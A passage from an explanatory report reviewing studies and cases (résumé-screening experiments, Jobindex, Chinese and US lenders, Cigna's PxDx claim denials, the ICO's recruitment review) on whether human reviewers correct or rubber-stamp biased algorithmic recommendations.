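The first scenario had no recommendations. The other three had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. They based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked résumés, so it favoured white candidates in 61% to 84% of cases, depending on the job's status and the comparison group. Other participants saw the reverse bias, which favoured non-white candidates at the same rates. Severely biased recommendations included only candidates from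 one group.

The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Simulated recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9% | 14% |

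Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. Under moderate bias, they favoured white candidates about as often as the recommendations did. Under severe bias, they departed from the recommended group in roughly 10% to 15% of cases. As a safeguard, these participants would have removed only a small part of the severe bias and almost none of the moderate bias, which resembled that of real language models.

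Doubting the recommendations offered limited protection. Among participants who called them unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by an average of 4% when it matched common racial stereotypes and by 49% when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is obvious. If so, reviewers could catch a model that rejects Black candidates for management jobs but miss one with a less familiar bias.

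Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test timed how quickly they sorted words and pictures, to measure whether they associated white people with high status more readily than they did other groups. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%. For example, participants chose more Black candidates for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, however, the change was mainly that participants chose fewer of them for low-status jobs, so weakening a stereotype did not always help the minority group.

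The University of Washington overstated this result when it announced a 13% drop in bias. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect in combination with the job's status, but no comparison between specific conditions was significant. The analysis found no significant evidence that taking the test first made people follow the AI less. An employer that used the test as training would be relying on a trend from one experiment.

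The main result is difficult to apply to real hiring because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants had to leave out one of four similar people, and often only the recommendation distinguished them, so following it didn't mean losing a better candidate. A recruiter with a real shortlist can usually find some difference in experience or skills that gives them a reason to disagree. The experiment can't show how often people would reject a clearly stronger candidate on a model's recommendation.

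The résumés were also artificial. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 people rated them so that the researchers could match candidates on quality. The researchers then added names and memberships, such as a role in an Asian student association, to indicate race. These signals were clearer than those in many real résumés, which should have made the bias easier to notice, but participants still followed the biased recommendations.

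The researchers chose the four-minute limit, about one minute for each qualified candidate, to match the pressure of real résumé screening. It is reasonably realistic for a recruiter with hundreds of applications, but less so for an officer assessing a mortgage. Every participant had the same limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether more time would have helped.

The published figures come from relatively attentive participants, because the researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios (15%) in which someone had chosen the unqualified candidate. They removed another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526. The participants were not professional recruiters, despite the headline of Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026).

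### Why the two experiments differ

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute their result to algorithm aversion, while Wilson and colleagues describe people who gave up their independent judgment in favor of the AI's. The results may differ partly because of who took part. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found across six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

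That comparison involved 70 national security professionals and 301 lay people, and the professionals heavily discounted any advice they received, according to a summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). They may therefore have been confident in their own judgment without particularly disliking algorithms. The Joint Research Centre's experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody in it received advice from a person.

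The tasks also differed in ways that probably affected how much each group relied on a model. The European professionals stated their own preferences before they began and could compare them with the model's recommendations. They had money at stake, their applicants differed in visible ways, and some were warned about discrimination. The American participants chose among similar candidates, with little time and no financial reward for choosing well.

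Selective adherence may explain both results. It is the tendency to follow advice when it suits one's existing beliefs or preferences and disregard it otherwise. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe earlier research in which people were more likely to accept an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The earlier researchers found no general tendency to defer to algorithms. They also found no selective adherence among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm.

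If this idea is right, professionals with their own preferences in the Joint Research Centre's experiment accepted the grades that matched those preferences and ignored the rest, which kept the overall rate of agreement low. In the American experiment, most participants had no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so they accepted the advice because it rarely conflicted with what they wanted.

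Gaudeul and colleagues support this interpretation in their conclusion, stating that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. But that pattern can arise without selective adherence. Suppose that, without advice, one recruiter would choose the man in 55% of mixed pairs and another in 45%. If a recommendation for the man adds five percentage points to each rate, the rates become 60% and 50%. The first recruiter agrees with the model more often, although the advice influenced both equally.

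Selective adherence would mean that advice has a larger effect on people who already agree with it. The researchers' main test found little sign of this. Professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one. The comparisons by gender and nationality gave mixed results. The generic model shifted men's choices towards male applicants more than it shifted women's, which fits the theory. But it also seems to have led Italian professionals to disfavour Italian applicants, which they had not done when working alone.

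The American results fit only a weak version of the theory. On average, participants associated white people with high status, so selective adherence should have made them more willing to accept recommendations of white candidates for high-status jobs, but they followed recommendations of non-white candidates just as closely. Their individual scores on the association test did not predict their choices either. A simpler explanation is that people rely more on a recommendation when they have little other information, although neither experiment tested this directly.

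Smaller hiring experiments have also produced mixed results. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people to select candidates for two jobs using algorithmic scores that they could edit. When asked directly, about 60% of those given biased scores said they had not noticed the bias. Yet the group with biased scores changed more of them than the group with unbiased scores did, so some people evidently corrected individual results without recognising the pattern. People with more negative attitudes towards the candidates' group were less likely to notice the bias. This is a problem for a company that relies on reviewers to protect that group, because reviewers who are likely to share the model's bias are less likely to report it.

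*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports another experiment, in which participants without recommendations often chose candidates of a foreign background. When the system recommended such a candidate, participants were less likely to choose that person. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as the cause. Selective adherence explains this poorly, since participants often chose these candidates when they had no recommendations.

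Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers catch unfair recommendations. Everyone who used a model in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how each characteristic, including gender in the generic model, affected the grade. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports a similar result from a personnel selection task.

### Experts in a real admissions office

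By contrast, a study outside commerce looked at experienced university admissions staff making real decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models on the university's past decisions, one using the previous year's applications and the other the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores on a ten-point scale to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers.

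Applicants barely benefited from being shown with the higher of their two scores, which suggests that officers did not follow the scores closely. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it did not grow consistently as the scores moved further apart. The researchers also found no significant effect within groups such as first-generation students or under-represented minorities.

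The scores could still have had an effect that matters to applicants. The experiment could rule out only average effects larger than about one percentage point, and in this group an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

The university used the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. It set no cut-off, and officers read essays and recommendation letters before deciding. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers gave the scores little weight or used them but treated small differences as unimportant. The distinction would matter to a lender, because officers who discount only small differences could still refuse nearly everyone with a very low score.

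An officer who ignores an arbitrary one-point difference between the models' scores might still accept a bias that lowers both. Both models were trained on the same university's decisions, so they could share a bias against some applicants. The experiment compared the two models with each other and did not test either against a fairer alternative.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Controlled experiments can establish that a recommendation changed people's choices, which is hard to do from a company's records alone. When a model and an officer both refuse an applicant, the records do not show whether the officer followed the model or reached the same conclusion independently. The experiments are good evidence that a biased recommendation can influence people who are free to reject it, including professionals who have received a warning.

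The experiments are much less informative about how strongly a model's recommendations will influence reviewers at a particular company. The strongest advice moved European professionals about five percentage points from an even split, while one-sided recommendations moved American participants about 40 points. A lender could not use either figure to predict its own officers' behavior, because they might be experienced and know their files well, but might also have targets, little time, and scores presented as company policy. Laboratory sessions are also too short to show whether reviewers put in less effort over months of similar cases. They do not explain why recruiters at Jobindex made the model's proposals more balanced between men and women, as Kaya and Bogers found.

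The two large experiments also don't show whether reviewers protect individual fairness, since neither tested whether reviewers would notice another person's debt in an applicant's file. Lee and colleagues cite work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. That is discouraging, but a loan officer who can check documents may be more likely to find an error than someone who sees only a prediction.

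A company can measure part of this by copying the admissions experiment. A lender with two equally accurate credit models could randomly choose which score its officers see, then check whether approvals follow the displayed score. This would show directly how strongly its decisions depend on the model, which is the question under the SCHUFA judgment. The experiment would not detect a bias that both models share.

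## What happens to fairness when staff can override a model at work?

The effects of letting staff override a model differ across the few companies researchers have studied. At a Danish job portal, recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the model proposed. In a lending experiment, evaluators corrected some mistaken refusals. But human review raised interest rates on an American lending platform, and pressure to approve more loans seems to have made officers at a Chinese lender less careful. Only some of these studies measured gaps between groups. Others measured errors against individuals, or only the lender's profit, and profit is at best indirect evidence about fairness.

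### Recruiters who contacted more women than the model proposed

At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers compared the candidates the model proposed for each vacancy with those chosen by recruiters who skipped the model's list and by recruiters who checked it before searching the CV database. The recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times, or roughly 23 times per vacancy. The researchers measured group fairness by women's selection-rate ratio, averaged over 27 months.

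The model-only comparison group consists of the model's highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, as many as the recruiter contacted. These are roughly the people Jobindex would have contacted if it had let the model decide.

| Candidates | Women's selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| Model's top picks | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
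| – candidates they found afterwards | 0.88 |

The advantage of checking the list came from the search that followed. Compared with recruiters who never looked at the list, the ratio was slightly lower among candidates taken from it but clearly higher among those found afterwards. Kaya and Bogers conclude that seeing the list first improved the later search, but they could not establish how. Recruiters may have noticed what kinds of candidate were missing and looked for them.

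The best evidence that recruiters corrected the model comes from the vacancies where they checked its list. The model's top picks for those vacancies had a ratio of 0.71, while the candidates recruiters contacted from the same lists had a ratio of 0.79. Because the vacancies are the same, differences between types of job can't explain the gap, but the model's ranking might explain part of it. Women made up a larger share of its higher-ranked candidates than of the full list, and a recruiter who also searches elsewhere may take only a few names from the top.

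Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness between vacancies, so a few unusually fair-minded recruiters probably did not produce the result. A more even mix did not seem to reduce candidates' interest, since vacancies with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive replies. Jobindex rarely learns whom employers hire, so it is unclear whether more women got jobs as a result.

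These recruiters had much more freedom than the American laboratory participants who reproduced a model's racial bias. They could search more than 180,000 CVs, whereas the participants chose from only five candidates.

### What the Jobindex ratio leaves out

The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weaker evidence than the correction within the list, because Jobindex did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters often decided whether to check the list based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. If they checked it mainly for office jobs rather than building trades, the ratio could be higher with the list even if the list had no effect.

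The model's own picks suggest that the vacancies differed before recruiters chose anyone. The ratio for those picks was 0.710 where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 across all vacancies. Recruiters checked the list for 63% of vacancies, so the ratio for the rest must have been about 0.68. That difference of roughly 0.03 could account for much of the 0.04 advantage of checking the list. Kaya and Bogers give the advantage as 0.063 in their text, but their means for the two sets of recruiters differ by only 0.041. The larger figure matches the gap between recruiters who skipped the list and the later searches of those who checked it.

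The ratio also barely accounts for qualifications. In the main analysis, everyone whose CV was online that month counts as a possible candidate, so a nurse counts as someone the recruiter passed over for an electrician's job. If employers advertise more jobs in trades where most workers are men, the ratio will fall below 1 even if recruiters treat qualified men and women equally.

Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing contacted candidates with the CVs in the same job category. Men had the advantage in 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, although 64% of childcare CVs are from women. It was 1.39 for executives and board members, and 2.43 for medical secretaries. These figures include both vacancies where recruiters checked the list and vacancies where they skipped it, so they do not show whether the list helped women within any occupation.

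Among recruiters who checked the list, the ratio rose over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the model's top picks also rose, and Jobindex never retrained the model during the study. A change in the mix of people in the database could explain both trends.

### A few well-aimed overrides

For a loan applicant, fairness can also mean not being refused by mistake. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and co-authors, examined whether loan evaluators can catch an accurate model's mistakes. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about each applicant, and only some saw the reasons behind the model's recommendation. Evaluators and the model together made better decisions than either did alone, although the gain varied across the four conditions.

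In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Lu distinguishes between approving someone who later defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid. The evaluators reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals. This improved individual fairness, but it does not show whether men and women, or members of different ethnic groups, benefited equally.

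The evaluators needed only a few overrides to achieve this. Following the model made sense in most cases, and frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The useful overrides tended to come when the model's reasons seemed to contradict each other, such as when it recommended refusal even though most of the factors it highlighted pointed towards repayment. Seeing the reasons helped evaluators choose the right cases to override, without making them disagree much more often. Results did not improve when evaluators disagreed simply because they and the model decided in different ways. As in the earlier worked example, the benefit depends on which cases reviewers choose, so a lender can't judge reviewers by their override rate alone.

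Explanations did not reliably help people catch bad recommendations in the personnel selection experiments. They may have worked better here because evaluators could compare the model's reasons with a real loan application. The kind of mistake also matters, because evaluators can spot an internal contradiction in a single file but may miss a consistent bias against a group if the reasons given for each applicant look plausible.

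### What staff know that the model does not

Overriding a model is easier to justify when staff have information the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company's model made all the decisions. The company then brought in loan officers, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge to cover high risks.

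The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
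|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan; estimated for the model) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The model had advised against lending to 61% of these borrowers, but officers lent to them anyway. On average, officers set more generous terms than the model did. The lender's average profit was also higher, although officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of loans.

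Officers added more profit when they recorded information from outside the model's data, such as a relative's willingness to help with repayments or an explanation for a lawsuit or an unusual cash flow. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. Hearing such explanations also serves individual fairness, because applicants can put a misleading record in context.

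Other information that helped the lender may be less fair. Officers added more profit on loans to the 34% of people in the sample whom existing clients or acquaintances had referred. A referral may be good evidence of reliability, but newcomers and people without the right contacts can't easily get one. If one ethnic group has fewer contacts among existing clients, using referrals could make decisions more accurate and still widen the gap between groups. Chen and colleagues did not measure such gaps.

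An older experiment also suggests that private information is valuable. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders that used a machine-generated credit risk model, and gave half of them more freedom to depart from its recommendations. This discretion reduced credit risk on average. According to Chen and colleagues, the reduction was greatest for private clients without social media accounts, perhaps because a model may have less information about them.

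The Chinese officers did worse when a borrower also had loans from other institutions, where the model probably had the advantage. In these cases, the officers' contribution to profit was lower by about 1.5% of the amount lent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that a decade of experience made officers better judges than the model.

The researchers also treat officers' requests for documents that the model has already processed, such as financial statements, as algorithm aversion. This interpretation is questionable because European regulators expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and an officer who asks for the accounts may be doing that. The requests were associated with lower profit when the researchers examined them separately, but the association was no longer significant once they included the other factors.

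Chen and colleagues' profit figures assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under the model's terms, which usually meant a smaller and shorter loan at a higher rate. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects that this assumption hides some of the officers' worst decisions. If an officer's larger loan pushed a borrower into default, the calculation assumes the borrower would also have defaulted under the model's terms. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they excluded loans in default, but this also removes the cases Liu is concerned about.

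The sample includes no refused applicants, because Chinese privacy rules bar the company from keeping their data. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse people whom the model would approve, but researchers cannot count wrongful refusals from this sample. The 61% figure also does not show what share of the model's refusals the officers reversed.

Extra approvals don't necessarily benefit borrowers either. The company treats a payment as a default once it is ten days late, and its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. For someone who can't afford the loan, the model's refusal might have been better.

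Human review can also improve predictions while making borrowers worse off. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) examined loan applications from 2007 to 2020 at LendingClub, a US platform that connected borrowers with investors. LendingClub's model assessed borrowers, and the company then randomly selected some for verification by staff. The paper found that, among borrowers with identical observable credit profiles, those who went through verification paid significantly higher interest rates.

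The reviewers had apparently noticed real risks. Their rate increases helped predict who would default, even after the researchers accounted for the model's prediction. Further tests suggested that the increases mainly reflected existing risk, and that the higher rates themselves caused few of the additional defaults. Woo and colleagues believe that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the model. Staff who verify an application might also learn something missing from the platform's data.

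This result is not clearly an improvement in how individuals were treated. Some risky borrowers may have received rates that better matched their risk. But two people with the same profile could pay different rates because LendingClub happened to select only one of them for review. Human review also left reliable borrowers worse off when it raised their rates.

### What staff are rewarded for

Reviewers may also raise rates to protect themselves. Woo and colleagues attribute part of the increase to caution, because reviewers consider some mistakes worse than others. A reviewer may expect blame if a borrower defaults, but nobody is likely to notice if a good borrower pays too much. Even an unprejudiced reviewer would then have a reason to treat uncertain cases harshly. If staff find one group's records harder to interpret, this caution could also create a disparity between groups.

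The Chinese lender's officers had a reason to be lenient. In the first half of 2024, the company cared about how many loans they approved but did not explicitly consider loan quality when evaluating officers. A large screen in the meeting room showed officers' progress in real time. When officers had fallen behind their colleagues, their contribution to profit was lower by about 0.7% of the amount lent. An applicant's terms may therefore have depended partly on how many loans the officer had already approved.

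Chen and colleagues also found that officers contributed less to profit when the borrower came from their home town, by about 1% of the amount lent. They interpret this as favouritism, which would be unfair to similar applicants from elsewhere. It could also create a group disparity if most officers came from the same region.

However, the evidence on home towns is fragile. In slides that accompany the paper, Chen and colleagues also predict the actual profit on each loan from the profit they estimate for the model. In that analysis, the effect of a shared home town disappears, but the effect of falling behind colleagues remains.

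On July 1, 2024, the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on those loans. The estimated cost of a shared home town then fell from about 1.6% of the amount lent to a statistically insignificant 0.3%. Officers also made more profitable use of what they learned about a borrower's family support and business prospects.

The new policy also had drawbacks. When officers fell behind their colleagues, their contribution dropped by more than it had before. Their changes were also less profitable during the busiest hours than at other times, which had not been the case in the first half of the year. Chen and colleagues suggest that decisions became more tiring once officers had to worry about quality. But they compared only two halves of one year, and some of the change could have come from a reorganisation at about the same time, when the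 company separated the loan department from the department that finds applicants.

### Whether staff can see a group trait

A model can favour one gender without using gender as an input, and staff may be able to correct this. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, studied such a case at a microlender in China. Evaluators saw either 12 standard facts about an applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history, or a longer list of about 70, which added online shopping, phone use, movements and spending on online games.

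According to the W. P. Carey School of Business paper *Better together*, the model relied heavily on gaming to judge creditworthiness, which favoured men because they are more likely to play. Evaluators who had both the longer file and the model's reasons tended to reduce this bias. This improvement in group fairness suggests a practical use for explanations. An evaluator who learns that gaming helped one applicant can question whether another should be refused for not gaming.

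Default rates fell as well. With the longer file, the rate was 10.6% for evaluators without the model, 5.2% for the model alone, and 3.1% for evaluators who had the model's recommendation and reasons. But only people who receive a loan can default on it, so a lender could achieve a low rate by refusing many good applicants. *The Power of Disagreement* found fewer wrongful refusals in an experiment with the same four conditions, which makes this explanation less likely. Because the two papers share an author and a design, their evidence is not fully independent.

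Evaluators can also narrow a gender gap while being biased themselves. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that human evaluators at an online microlender favoured women. If a model favours men and its evaluators favour women, their joint decisions can look balanced because the two biases offset each other. That balance could disappear if the lender updated the model or hired different evaluators.

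Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, found that women at a Peruvian bank received smaller loans than comparable men when officers who could see applicants' gender made the decision.

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and dates of birth from its recruiters, which gives them less opportunity to act on gender. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned its bias from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos. If so, hiding these details has made recruiters' decisions fairer than the ones the model learned from. Recruiters may still guess gender from a person's education or career, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that some may have tried to contact a more diverse group. An employer that shows its recruiters names and photos can't assume that they would correct a model in the same way.

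Showing staff a more balanced list may not eliminate bias when they can see candidates' gender. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias for some professions, but bias persisted for others where people had strong preferences.

An employer can hide gender from recruiters and still record it elsewhere to check for disparities. Jobindex stopped asking new candidates for their gender in September 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names. They tested this method on candidates who had stated their gender. It could not classify 5.5% of them, but it was almost always right about the rest.

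## Why does human review become a formality, and what makes it work better?

Many reviewers have only a score, a long queue of cases and a button to click. They tend to accept what the model recommends, often because of how their employer organises the work. By contrast, recruiters at Jobindex could search a whole database for better candidates, and loan officers in Zhejiang spent half an hour talking to each applicant. Some causes of this tendency to accept recommendations have practical remedies, but researchers have tested only a few of the remedies, and mostly for accuracy rather than fairness.

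### Too many cases to read

Companies usually buy a model to save staff time, so a review that takes as long as the original decision removes much of the benefit. The ICO, the UK regulator, drew on evidence from more than 30 employers for its March 2026 report *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

Most of these employers believed the tool only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But according to the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on green candidates and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections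 as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

The candidates who most needed a careful reading were therefore the least likely to get it. This is a failure of individual fairness, and it could also affect group fairness. If the tool scores one group too low, more of its members' answers will go unread.

The volume of applications makes it hard to keep human review from becoming a formality. In an example from the chapter *Key findings*, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Spending six minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, about half a year of one recruiter's time. Because employers thought people were making the decisions, they had not put in place the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions.

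The employers took part voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so they may not be typical. The ICO found that review was often nominal, but it examined how the employers organised recruitment rather than what happened to candidates, so we don't know how many good candidates lost an interview as a result.

### Batch denials at Cigna

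In a more extreme case, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal company documents.

The claims went through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they do not, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, called medical directors, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing off 50 took about ten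 seconds.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would lead it to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review of each claim would probably have cost more than it saved.

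Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and defended the process in a press release that July (Cigna, 2023). In a fuller reply, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way. The check happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. Cigna also said that doctors reviewed the mismatches and had no incentive to deny claims, and that the software only matched codes and did not use AI.

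A doctor who receives PxDx's proposed denials is in much the same position as a reviewer who receives a model's recommendations, even though PxDx appears to apply a fixed list rather than a model trained on past claims. The 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see, so it is not evidence of how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. A quick denial can also be correct. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. The reporting is strong evidence that the review was nominal, but it does not establish how many patients lost money they were owed.

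Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. According to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the judge in the California case dismissed the main claim for benefits in March 2025 but allowed two others to continue, one for breach of Cigna's duty to act in plan members' interests and one for violation of California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs argue that state law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna says that its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a denial. It also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative in that filing.

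The dispute is still at an early stage. In August 2026 the two sides asked the court to approve a new timetable in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would ask to represent a wider class of patients on October 29, 2026, and most other motions would be due by May 17, 2027.

### Little feedback and a cost for disagreeing

Reviewers can learn from their overrides only if they find out which ones were right. Lenders' records show when a borrower defaults, but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid. Loan officers therefore hear mainly about their mistaken approvals, which encourages them to accept the model's refusals even where the model is often wrong.

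Recruiters also rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed. Appeals could provide some of the missing information, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Disagreeing can also take more work than agreeing. A reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click, but may have to read the file, write a justification and ask a manager before overriding it. Reviewers also risk more blame when they override the model, because they can blame it for a mistake only if they followed its recommendation.

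Targets add to the pressure. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Even if Cigna did not reward denials, the cases reached the doctors as proposed denials, so the quickest way to clear them was to deny them. The pressure does not have to be explicit. The bankers and HR staff interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

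### Less reason to check a better model

Even without targets, people have less reason to check a model that is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes this choice mathematically. Checking a case has a cost, C, expressed as a share of what a correct decision is worth to the reviewer. The reviewer checks only if:

probability that the recommendation is wrong > C

If C is 0.1, the reviewer will check a case with a 15% chance of error but not one with a 5% chance. As the model improves, fewer cases are worth checking, so the reviewer now misses some errors they would previously have found. The combined accuracy of the reviewer and the model can therefore fall as the model gets better, recovering only when the model is almost perfect. This result assumes that a reviewer who checks a case always finds the right answer.

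Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills. The recruiters had to select candidates on mathematical ability alone, so Dell'Acqua could tell whether each decision was correct. Some recruiters had no AI. The others each had an AI whose recommendations they knew were right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or almost always.

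The table gives estimates for the last 32 applications, after the recruiters had practised and received feedback.

| AI recommendations | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Almost always accurate | 85% | 19 | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the 85% accurate one. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people more careful than usual, rather than the better AI making them less careful.

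The extra time brought little benefit. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but that result was of borderline statistical significance.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better results by giving its staff a less accurate AI. This recommendation is doubtful, because a company that always followed the 85% accurate AI would have made more correct decisions than recruiters with either imperfect AI. On average, recruiters with the better AI made its results worse by disagreeing with it in the wrong cases, so over-reliance can't fully explain their performance.

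Other research suggests this is common. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. People working with AI generally did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person reduced performance in the studies where AI outperformed people, but the combination did better where people were at least as good as the AI.

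Dell'Acqua did not compare results between groups of candidates, but the incentive to stop checking could affect group fairness. Suppose a lender tells its officers that a model is 95% accurate. The model could be about 97% accurate for most applicants but only 80% accurate for a group that makes up a tenth of them. Officers who rely on the overall figure would have little reason to check any decisions, including those about the smaller group.

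### What a single file cannot show

An attentive reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a group disparity, because it does not appear in any one file. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B, as in the earlier worked example, and an officer sees ten applications from each group every day. On more than one day in four, group B will have at least as many approvals as group A by chance. The officer would need to tally about 120 applications from each group to have a good chance of confirming the gap statistically.

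Officers have no reason to keep such a tally unless asked, and they may not know which group an applicant belongs to, so someone with access to all the decisions has to compare outcomes across groups. *Key findings* reports that many of the employers that spoke to the ICO had not fully assessed whether their outcomes were biased, although a few reviewed them regularly. Without such reviews, a gap between groups could persist even if managers read every application.

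### Does a nominal reviewer do harm?

Critics argue that having a reviewer who changes nothing can be worse than admitting that a machine decides. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator instead of the system and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over it.

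Something similar happened at Cigna, where a medical director, not the executives who had designed PxDx, signed the letter refusing to cover a patient's vitamin D test. The news reports also named three medical directors and gave the number of claims each had denied. The doctors bore some blame because they could have refused to sign, but Cigna had created a process that made reading each file impractical.

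Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. By adding a reviewer, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have to reject. Green writes about government, but a company can likewise use a reviewer to reassure customers and regulators.

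Wilson, Swana and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental credentials. They object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A loan refusal usually involves no such return path, so the phrase can suggest more control than the reviewer has. They recommend asking what effect the reviewer has on decisions and what evidence there is for it.

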